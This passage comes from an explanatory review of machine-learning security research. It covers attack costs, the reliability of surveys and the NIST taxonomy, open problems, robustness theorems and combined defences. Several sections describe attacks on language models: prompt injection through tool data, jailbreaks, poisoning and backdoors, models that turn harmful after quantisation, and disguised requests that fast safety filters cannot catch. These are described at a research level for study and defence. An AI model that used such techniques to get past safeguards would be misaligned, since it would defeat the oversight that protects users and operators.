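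The third is about cost. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the team in third place needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an optimisation method. Researchers usually compare attacks by the number of queries, which favours the winners, but a criminal who is paying for people's time might prefer the other team's attack. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

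Defenders of the research have two main replies. One is that a successful attack may leave no trace, which weakens the evidence from databases and detector logs. Even when investigators find an altered page, they usually can't tell from it whether somebody calculated the change or guessed it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that the question is open, and said at the end of their presentation that they could not yet prove their claim. Later papers are sometimes less cautious. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detectors, cites the lack of any confirmed attack using gradients as a reason to avoid expensive defences. Its better argument is that such attacks are difficult in practice, because outsiders can't see a detector's parameters or easily query it.

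The other reply, made by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), is that defenders must also prepare for future attacks. This can matter when a defence changes which attack is most profitable. An attacker's expected profit is *pG* − *c*, where *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain and *c* the cost. Suppose a phishing page that gets through earns $1,000. Blurring the logo costs $10 and works 20% of the time, for an expected profit of $190. A calculated attack costs $600 and works 70% of the time, for an expected profit of $100. The criminal therefore blurs the logo, as Apruzzese and colleagues would predict. If the defender then trains the detector on blurred logos and cuts their success rate to 1%, the expected profit from blurring falls to zero and the calculated attack becomes the better choice.

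Both sides can be right, because the priority depends on how good a company's defences already are. A company should first fix its weakness to simple tricks such as blurred logos, and once it has blocked those, it has more reason to worry about attacks that take more effort. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) adds that using gradients matters less than the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper suggests. An attacker without gradients could make random changes to a malicious file, keep whichever worked best and repeat, which is similar to a gradient attack but less efficient.

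Calculated attacks are also likely to get cheaper as coding agents get better at designing them. If an agent cut the cost in the phishing example from $600 to $100, the expected profit would rise to $600, and the criminal would choose the calculated attack even if blurred logos still worked. This may already be happening, and records from 2022 wouldn't show it.

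## How reliable are the surveys as guides?

With so few dependable records of real attacks, most teams will learn about the threats from surveys. Survey writers decide which of several thousand papers to include and how to describe each one, and readers seldom check either decision.

### How the authors chose their papers

Chen and Babar describe their procedure in some detail. They searched DBLP (an index of computer-science papers), Google Scholar and the wider web, and accepted patents, slides and course material as well as papers. Each search combined words such as "attack", "privacy" or "security" with the phrase "learning based system" or "artificial intelligence system". They read titles and abstracts, followed citations backwards and forwards, and kept 141 papers. By their count, 52 of these are about threats.

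The two phrases are a strange choice, because neither appears in the title of any threat paper in their tables. *BadNets*, for instance, refers to "deep neural networks". They must have found these papers through matches elsewhere in the text or by following citations. Following citations works well for famous papers, but it can miss new work that nobody has cited yet and work from communities that rarely cite each other. Their bibliography of 213 entries omits both surveys by Barreno and colleagues, although it includes the same group's 2008 paper on poisoning a spam filter.

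Nobody could repeat Chen and Babar's search exactly, because they don't give its date, the number of results or their rule for keeping a paper. They say they may have missed papers but believe they covered most of the key studies. In the March 2023 draft of the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues reported that the literature included more than 5,000 papers from 2021 and 2022 alone, and called an exhaustive survey almost impossible. Chen and Babar's 52 threat papers are therefore a small sample, and the split between data, models and systems partly reflects where they looked.

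NIST relied more on experts. Vassilev and colleagues describe their method in one sentence, as a literature review combined with conversations with experts and their own research. They also revised the text after outside comments, including some from staff of the NSA, the FBI, Germany's information-security office and Google before the March 2023 draft. NIST (2023) then took public comments until the end of September. This process lets specialists spot a missing attack that no search string would find. But it is slow. NIST issued an earlier draft in October 2019 and approved the first edition only in January 2024. The process is also impossible to repeat, and experts may favour work they know well. Alina Oprea co-wrote both the taxonomy and the paper that proposed TRIM, a defence the taxonomy covers. That isn't evidence of bias, but a published search procedure would make bias easier to rule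 out.

Some surveys give readers even less information for judging their reliability. In *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence*, Oseni, Moustafa and colleagues (2020) compare 16 "high-quality systematic reviews" without explaining how they found them or judged their quality. A systematic review normally states its search method and its rules for including papers. Oseni and colleagues label 15 of the 16 as systematic, including one that they criticise in the same table as a selective review of a small fraction of the work.

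### Twenty-eight rows marked "None"

Chen and Babar's three threat tables have a column for defences. In more than half of the rows, the entry is "None".

| Type of attack | Papers, according to the text | Rows in the table | Rows marked "None" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| Model | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| System | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 52 | 51 | 28 |

The missing row is probably a slip. A more serious risk is that a hurried reader will take "None" to mean that no defence exists, when at most it means that the listed paper did not offer one. Chen and Babar mark *BadNets* "None", but other rows under the same heading name DeepInspect and TABOR, two tools for detecting backdoors. They also mark the 2016 model-extraction attack by Tramèr and others "None", but two rows down they list PRADA, which detects extraction.

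Even the narrower meaning doesn't always hold. A 2017 paper by Blanchard and others, with "Byzantine tolerant gradient descent" in its title, proposes a defence for shared training in which some participants are malicious, yet Chen and Babar mark it "None". That defence, Krum, appears in the next row, beside an attack by Bhagoji and others. But Chen and Babar write in their own text that this attack showed that the two defences in the row could not be relied on, so a defence named in this column doesn't necessarily provide protection.

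The low count for systems is misleading too. Two of the seven "studies" are surveys of hardware security, and the entry for each is just "Yes", with no defence named. The tables are a useful reading list, but the column is not a reliable guide to how well each part of a system is defended.

### Gaps that new surveys claim to fill

Many surveys include a table of earlier ones and what they lack, to show why a new one is needed. Chen and Babar give 12 reviews a cross for secure development practice, including one called *Secure deep learning engineering*. They explain in the text that this review offers no actionable steps, which may be fair, but readers who see only the cross will miss that explanation.

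The table also leaves out some closely related papers. Chen and Babar's bibliography includes *Security engineering for machine learning* by McGraw and others, and *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* by Xiong and others. Both titles suggest an interest in how to build secure systems, but neither paper appears in the comparison. The survey by Biggio and Roli is also missing. Chen and Babar's stage-by-stage treatment may still have been new, but the table understates how much related work already existed.

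Oseni and colleagues claim that earlier authors had made minimal effort to compare security and privacy together. Yet they describe the survey by Papernot and colleagues, one of the 16 surveys they cover, as a review of those two subjects. Several of the limitations they list are other authors' choices of topic, such as one survey's restriction to attacks in computer vision. Other criticisms are more useful because a reader can check them, such as that a 2019 taxonomy of attacks omitted defences.

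### How quickly coverage dates

A survey's treatment of language models is a good indication of its age. Barreno and colleagues in 2010, and Papernot and colleagues in 2016, wrote before anyone had released a chatbot like ChatGPT, so it is understandable that they omit attacks on one. Chen and Babar revised their survey in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, but cite nothing later than 2022. Their tables list language models as targets of tampered pretrained weights, copying and altered text, but don't include prompt injection.

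NIST's documents show how fast the subject changed. In the March 2023 draft, Vassilev and colleagues discussed large language models mainly as a privacy risk and included no chapter on generative systems. They aimed to cover the most widely studied and effective attacks, which tends to exclude anything new. The first edition, published ten months later, had a separate part on generative systems and two new keywords, "generative models" and "large language model". In the 2025 edition, that part is about 21 pages long, compared with 30 for predictive systems.

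The draft and the first edition of the NIST taxonomy share the report number "AI 100-2e2023", although NIST did not approve the first edition until 2 January 2024. A citation of "the 2023 NIST taxonomy" may therefore refer to either document, and only one of them has a part on generative systems.

Recent surveys can also have gaps. Wang and Luan's 2026 survey, for example, leaves prompt injection out of its main attack classes. The literature is also growing faster. Vassilev's total for 2021 to July 2024, combined with the draft's figure, implies a rise from roughly 210 papers a month in 2021 and 2022 to about 330 a month afterwards.

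NIST's web page for the 2025 edition lists a corrected file from April 2025. In June, NIST added a note about an error on page x, which Vassilev and colleagues have left for a future revision. The index of attack numbers begins on that page, so the note is worth reading for anyone who uses those numbers.

### Surveys written by machines

A newer worry is that no expert chose the papers a survey covers. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, compare the flood of AI-generated surveys to an attack that swamps a website with traffic. They collected 10,063 computer-science papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2020 and 2024 with "survey", "review", "overview" or "taxonomy" in the title. Both the yearly number of these papers and their average score from a program that detects AI-written text grew faster from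 around 2022–2023. The number of "abnormal" authors, who had posted more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators, also rose each year.

These signs make it likely that AI wrote a growing share of surveys, but they don't show how large that share is. Two other detectors also found faster growth after 2022. But their scores had already risen by 23% and 16% between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so part of the rise must have another cause. Lin and colleagues don't compare the growth in surveys with the growth in computer-science papers generally.

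Lin and colleagues' evidence on quality comes from smaller samples. In ten recent surveys on one machine-learning topic, any two shared 60–70% of their references on average. In another comparison, surveys on similar topics shared less than 40% before 2022 and more than 60% afterwards. AI tools that keep citing the same prominent papers could produce this pattern, but so could human authors writing about a fashionable topic with a short history. Either way, a claim that appears in five overlapping surveys may rest on only one piece of evidence. Lin and colleagues also report invented references, borrowed classifications and more than five reviews of the Model Context Protocol within about a month.

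Their data cover all of computer science, so they give no rate for security surveys.

### Would two experts write the same survey?

In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested how closely AI systems could match human surveys. They took 72 highly cited surveys about language models and had annotators map 3,815 cited papers to the categories in the surveys' diagrams. Seven research agents then received only the surveys' topics. The best agent found 20.92% of the papers the experts had cited, and the best of three newer agents found 25.14%.

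That low figure is better compared with the overlap between human-written surveys than with 100%. If Lin and colleagues are right that pre-2022 surveys on similar topics shared less than 40% of their references, a second human expert might also miss most of the first one's list. The samples differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that no single survey's bibliography defines a field.

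Zhang and colleagues also gave models the experts' papers and asked them only to sort them. They scored agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which looks at pairs of papers. Suppose one person sorts six papers into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another into {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. Of the 15 possible pairs, the first person puts 6 together, the second 3, and both agree on 2. Chance alone would give 6 × 3 / 15 = 1.2 shared pairs. The index is

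(2 − 1.2) / (4.5 − 1.2) ≈ 0.24

where 4.5 is the average of 6 and 3. A score of 1 means identical groups, and 0 is what chance would produce.

Two human annotators working independently on ten of the surveys had an agreement score of only 0.23, about the same as in this example. Models' agreement with the expert was 0.36. So although security surveys often put the same attack under different headings, that alone doesn't show carelessness.

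People did better on the structure above the groups. Their category trees were nearly five levels deep, about the same as the experts', while the models' trees averaged between three and four. On a measure that compares the chain of category names above each paper, the annotators averaged 53.91% agreement with the experts. The models averaged 28.21%, close to the 27.49% that a tree with no organisation would have scored. But the score depends mostly on using the right category names. When Zhang and colleagues kept an expert's category names and shuffled the papers among them at random, the score was still 77.29%. Convincing headings are therefore weak evidence that the papers under them are in the right place.

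### Checks for a reader

Most of these problems are visible to someone with the survey, its bibliography and an hour to spare.

- Look at the newest references instead of the date on the cover, and search the text for a recent attack that matters to your system, such as indirect prompt injection.
- Find out how the authors chose their papers. If they don't say, treat the survey as expert opinion and ignore any percentages based on its tables.
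- Recount one table, then open the papers behind a few of its rows. The row for Blanchard and others would have failed on the title alone.
- For any defence you plan to use, search for later papers that cite it, because a survey can list a defence that someone has already broken.
- Compare the table of earlier surveys with the bibliography, and look for related surveys that the authors cite but leave out.
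- Check that references exist. If one in ten is invented, five random checks will find a fake only 41% of the time, but 20 checks will find one 88% of the time.
- Read two surveys by unconnected groups, preferably ones with different bibliographies, and go to the original paper when they disagree.

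## Which problems did the surveys call unsolved, and what has happened to them since?

Three of the surveys list unsolved problems. In 2022 Chen and Babar proposed six research directions. The 2025 NIST taxonomy describes several more difficulties, four of them especially broad. In March 2026 Wang and Luan objected that researchers mostly study attacks in isolation. The table gives a verdict on each problem as of December 2026. "Superseded" means that the original question no longer fits the field well.

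| Problem | Survey | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints that data must satisfy | Chen and Babar | Unchanged |
| Data management that meets all three security goals | Chen and Babar | Partly met |
| Sound libraries | Chen and Babar | Partly met |
| Tests that work for all types of model | Chen and Babar | Superseded |
| Joint evaluation of hardware and software | Chen and Babar | Unchanged |
| Usable modelling frameworks | Chen and Babar | Partly met |
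| Trade-offs between accuracy, robustness, privacy and fairness | Vassilev and colleagues | Partly met |
| Theoretical limits on robustness | Vassilev and colleagues | Unchanged |
| Weak evaluation | Vassilev and colleagues | Partly met |
| Scale of training data | Vassilev and colleagues | Unchanged |
| Study of attacks in isolation | Wang and Luan | Partly met |

### Six requests from software engineering

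Chen and Babar wanted tools that learn what normal data look like and flag anything that doesn't conform, both before training and once the model is in use. For the spam filter, such a tool might learn a constraint relating a message's length to its number of links. This would catch clumsy poison, but a constraint on individual records would probably miss two other kinds. Hu and colleagues had most success in 2026 with poison written as ordinary prose, and Clarke and colleagues made training examples that had no effect until someone mixed them with clean data.

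The second request was for data management that protects confidentiality, integrity and availability together, for instance by proving that outsourced data are intact. Integrity has improved most. Six image datasets have gained cryptographic fingerprints, and the ETSI standard requires developers to publish fingerprints for the model components they share. But checking fingerprints can reduce availability, because it also rejects images with harmless changes.

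Libraries are safer than they were in 2022. Users can choose SafeTensors, and the maintainers of Keras and Skops fixed the six flaws that Digregorio and colleagues found. But nearly half of popular Hugging Face repositories still contained pickle files in March 2025.

Chen and Babar also hoped for one testing framework for many kinds of model and attack. They noted that a method designed for one type of network might not suit another, such as a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images by trying to fool a second network. A universal test now looks like the wrong goal, because a serious evaluation needs an attack designed for the particular defence. Models that accept both pictures and text add a further difficulty. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can alter both at once, so a defence designed for changes to only one is unlikely to work. Agents that write a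 new attack for each defence seem a better approach than a universal test.

Hardware and software need to be evaluated together because a model can change when a team prepares it for a particular device. Quantisation stores a model's parameters in fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 32, so that the model fits on a phone. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack in which a language model seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful after ordinary quantisation. A company that tests only the original could approve this model and ship a harmful compressed version. Some newer graphics cards can encrypt their traffic, but this protects one component and doesn't replace testing the whole system.

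The last request was for a practical modelling language that engineers could use to describe a system and its threats. *SecMLOps* now offers roles, controls and a worked threat analysis, but its experiment did not test the framework.

### A theorem about detectors

A theoretical limit can be a strong reason to give up on a defence, so its conditions matter. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) compared a classifier, which must label every input, with a detector, which may label an input or reject it instead.

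A detector is robust on a picture *x* at distance ε if it labels *x* correctly and, for every picture within ε of *x*, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr proved that someone with a detector that is robust at distance ε on 90% of pictures could use it to build a classifier that labels at least 90% of pictures correctly after an attacker has changed each one by up to ε/2.

Given an altered picture *x̂*, the classifier runs the detector and returns the label if there is one. If the detector rejects *x̂*, the classifier searches every picture within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label.

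The search always succeeds when the detector is robust on *x*, because *x* itself lies within ε/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different picture, *x*′, but

*d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x̂*) + *d*(*x̂*, *x*′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so *x*′ is within the range where the detector never accepts a picture with the wrong label. Error-correcting codes have the same property: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

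The theorem holds for any distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. It also places no limit on the classifier's computing time. Searching every nearby picture is intractable for a deep network, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable classifier or rule out a good detector.

Tramèr's construction, which turns a robust detector into a robust classifier, makes some claims about detectors hard to believe. It needs no extra data, and he argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A detector said to be robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best classifier trained without extra data reached only about 79% in 2021. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. Researchers, including Tramèr,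 had already broken many of these detectors.

Vassilev and colleagues summarise the result by calling detection equivalent to robust classification, without mentioning the halved distance or the unlimited search. Conversely, a robust classifier at ε/2 can be turned into a detector at ε by rejecting any picture that has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2, but their summary also omits that this lowers accuracy on clean pictures. The best CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% accuracy on clean pictures and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. If no stronger attack exists, the detector built from it would resist changes of up to 16/255 but correctly label only 75.28% of clean pictures.

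The theorem therefore applies to a detector that judges one input at a time and faces changes of limited size. It does not cover a service that also looks at an account's earlier queries, or a person who puts on a wig, which changes the image by much more than the limit of 8/255.

### Limits that depend on the data or the filter

Other theorems seem to rule out robust classifiers. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) proves that, for a broad class of data distributions, an attacker can fool any classifier that is even slightly accurate.

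High-dimensional geometry helps explain such results. When a ball's radius shrinks by 1%, the ball keeps 97% of its volume in three dimensions, but only about 0.004% (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) in 1,000 dimensions. If a class of pictures evenly filled a 1,000-dimensional ball, nearly every picture would lie close to the boundary, where a small change could move it out of the class.

Real images are not spread evenly across the space of possible images. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small part of the space, a condition natural images may well meet. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) used real datasets to estimate how far the geometry behind the impossibility theorems applies, and concluded that this geometry is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. The theorems are therefore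 a weak reason to stop looking for more robust image classifiers.

More training data and larger models have improved adversarial robustness for images, but less reliably for language. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which larger language models were not consistently more robust.

There are also impossibility results for language models. Vassilev and colleagues cite one under which, if a model has any chance of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore still leaves a prompt that can trigger it, though an attacker may not find that prompt easily.

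*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) studies filters that run much faster than the model they protect. It proves that, for any language model, someone could build a related model that responds to disguised harmful requests as the original would respond to the undisguised ones. No sufficiently fast filter can tell the disguised prompts from harmless ones. The theorem depends on this specially built model, so it doesn't prove that a filter must fail on a particular commercial chatbot, but it is a good reason not to rely on a small, fast filter alone.

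*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves limits on certain programs that wrap a model to block prompt injection. The proof does not cover training, changes to a system's architecture, ensembles of defences, human oversight or filters whose output can change abruptly, so the owner of a mail assistant could still, for example, remove its permission to contact strangers.

All these theorems still stand, and none of them shows that a system with several kinds of protection must fail.

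### What robustness costs

Vassilev and colleagues recommend looking for Pareto-optimal models, which cannot improve on one goal without getting worse on another. Bunzel's comparison includes two good candidates, MixedNUTS and MeanSparse. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, labels 95.23% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.6% for MeanSparse, but MeanSparse is more robust. The better choice depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do.

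A break-even point makes this concrete. Suppose an ordinary model has clean accuracy *a* and always fails under attack, while a robust one has clean accuracy *c* and accuracy *r* under attack. If attackers alter a share *q* of the inputs, the two models make equally many mistakes when

*q* = (*a* − *c*) / (*a* − *c* + *r*)

Using the best ordinary model and the most robust model for each set of pictures gives these results:

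| Pictures and limit on the change | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy under attack | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.9 points | 75.28% | 7.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 12.2 points | 62.12% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 20.95 points | 44.78% | 31.9% |

Few companies face attacks on 7% of their inputs, so an ordinary model often makes fewer mistakes overall than a robust one. But if a mistake on an attacked CIFAR-10 picture does 100 times as much harm as one on a clean picture, the robust model becomes worthwhile once attackers alter about one picture in 1,300.

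Making models robust reduces their accuracy less than it used to, but the loss is still large. Bunzel found that robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.16% clean accuracy in their best year, 2023, more than six points below the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, the best yearly average was 77.35%, in 2024, more than 13 points below the best ordinary model.

The other trade-offs are harder to quantify. Differential privacy reduces accuracy, as the experiments with handwritten digits showed. Vassilev and colleagues also cite conflicts between privacy and fairness and between robustness and explainability, and they regard a full account of these trade-offs as an open problem.

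### Better tests, but no control over the data

Vassilev and colleagues complain that papers on defences use different assumptions, so readers can't compare their results. They also want researchers to try to break their own defences and to report results on several goals together. RobustBench has done much to solve the first problem for image classifiers. For prompt injection, AgentDojo gives developers a shared test of whether data returned by tools can hijack an agent.

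Researchers still can't count on being able to run each other's defences, and better evaluation methods don't help with the ones nobody can run. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) chose 35 published techniques for making models more secure, private, fair or explainable. Eleven had no public code, and four more were designed for tabular data when the study needed images. Of the remaining 20, six had bugs that the researchers couldn't fix. They could use the other 14 (40% of the original 35), some after small updates.

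There has been less progress on the problems caused by the scale of training data. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no single organisation controls all the data behind a large model, and that few developers publish key details of their sources. They also warn that people with worse motives could use the free tools that artists use to poison images and discourage copying. Training methods with proven protection against poisoning don't yet work well for very large models.

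The 2025 experiments by Souly and colleagues make this more worrying, because a developer can't assume that billions of clean pages will dilute a small amount of poisoned data.

### Attacks that help each other

An attacker can use one attack to prepare another. Wang and Luan cite two studies in which poisoning made membership inference easier, and they suggest that poisoned models overfit more.

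The merchant's price offer from the earlier example shows how large the effect could be. Filters that had trained on the offer gave it average log-odds of 4.0, and filters that hadn't gave it 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a threshold test would identify about 46% of the filters that had trained on the offer. If the merchant's poison lowered the average for the other filters to 1.5 and changed nothing else, the test would identify about 97%.

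A thief can also use a copied model to prepare other attacks. The thief can study the copy without query limits, use it to design adversarial examples, or try to reconstruct the original training data. Wang and Luan describe a thief who then trains a new model on the reconstructed data and claims to have collected that data independently. The new model may not carry the owner's watermark.

Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can still weaken its protection. Wang and Luan report that fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to play characters lowered its average safety score from 95.06 to 83.32 and its score for resisting jailbreaks from 78.80 to 73.26.

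In their introduction, Wang and Luan write that an owner can make model extraction less effective by planting a backdoor in stolen copies. This is their best-known example of one attack hindering another. However, the thief may still get an accurate copy, which the owner can then make misbehave. The backdoor could deter a thief who knows about it, but it wouldn't stop the copying.

Defences can interfere with each other too. Wang and Luan cite evidence that adversarial training can make a model easier to copy. They assess six families of defence and rate four as partially effective, one as useful only for detection and one as not preventive. They want researchers to launch several attacks together or in sequence, include an attacker who adapts to the defence, and measure how much one attack helps another.

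### Combining eleven defences

Two months after that survey appeared, Sharma and colleagues published the most systematic of these experiments on combined defences. They packaged 11 of the working techniques so that a program could insert each one before, during or after training, or at deployment. The program generated more than 700 valid combinations and applied them to ResNet-20, a small image classifier, using CIFAR-10. It checked for interference by comparing each combination with the same combination minus one technique. It ignored changes below 2% and classed changes of 2–5% as moderate and larger ones as severe.

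Of 15 pairs of techniques that earlier researchers had studied, eight conflicted, meaning that at least one measure got noticeably worse. Adversarial training conflicted with differential privacy, watermarking and a method for explaining the model's decisions. Differential privacy did not conflict with the explanation method or outlier removal. The results agreed with at least one earlier study on 13 of the 15 pairs.

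The stage at which a defence acts can matter as much as its purpose:

| Pair of goals | Conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting adversarial examples and poison | Adversarial training, with backdoor repair after training | Adversarial training, with outlier removal before training |
| Resisting adversarial examples and identifying stolen copies by fingerprint | Robustness method used during training | Robustness method used after training |
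| Watermarking and resisting poison | Watermark, with backdoor repair after training | Watermark, with outlier removal before training |

Watermarking conflicts with backdoor repair because an owner often plants a watermark in the same way as an attacker plants a backdoor, so a repair tool may remove both. A fingerprint identifies a model from its natural decision boundary, without planting anything.

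Both defences in the first pair worked much better together than alone. In some larger combinations, removing outliers before adding the watermark generally gave better results than the reverse. A company that buys a watermarking tool and a data-cleaning tool from different suppliers might easily run them in the wrong order.

Sharma and colleagues report that defences used before or during training showed interference in more than 95% of combinations. Their definition of interference includes improvements as well as losses. They also kept each method's original training settings, so some conflicts may come from incompatible settings that an engineer could change. All the results are for one small network and one dataset of tiny images. The study is good evidence that a team should test its complete combination of defences, but a company can't use its results to choose defences for a language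 model.

### What specialists would fund first

In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), 53 specialists in AI reliability and security rated research areas from a list of 105. For each area they rated, they scored from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that solving its problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses), and how far they agreed that spending $10 million on it over two years would bring measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gave each area a score out of 25, and 76 areas had enough ratings to be ranked.

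| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Overseeing language-model agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Evaluation methods and measures | 14 | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 |
| Defending against poisoning and backdoors | 36 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 |
| Supply-chain integrity | 41 | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 |
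| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 51 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 |
| Robustness to adversarial perturbations | 65 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 |

The specialists agree with Vassilev and colleagues that evaluation needs work. Most of the problems in the security surveys rank much lower, but that doesn't mean the specialists consider them solved. Their survey was about severe harm, such as $10 billion in losses, and an attack that marks a rival merchant's orders as spam would not cause that much damage. Adversarial robustness in computer vision and all five privacy areas had too few ratings to rank.

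The exact positions are unreliable because so few people rated each area. Only four rated prompt injection. If one of them had given it two more points on each scale, its score would have risen to 15.94 and moved it from 51st place to 32nd or higher. The ratings also date from before March 2025, when fewer companies were using agents. The 2026 OWASP list ranks prompt injection first.

Specialists rated supply-chain integrity nearly as important as oversight of agents but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a larger, coordinated programme lasting two to five years. The slow move away from pickle files is consistent with that longer timescale.
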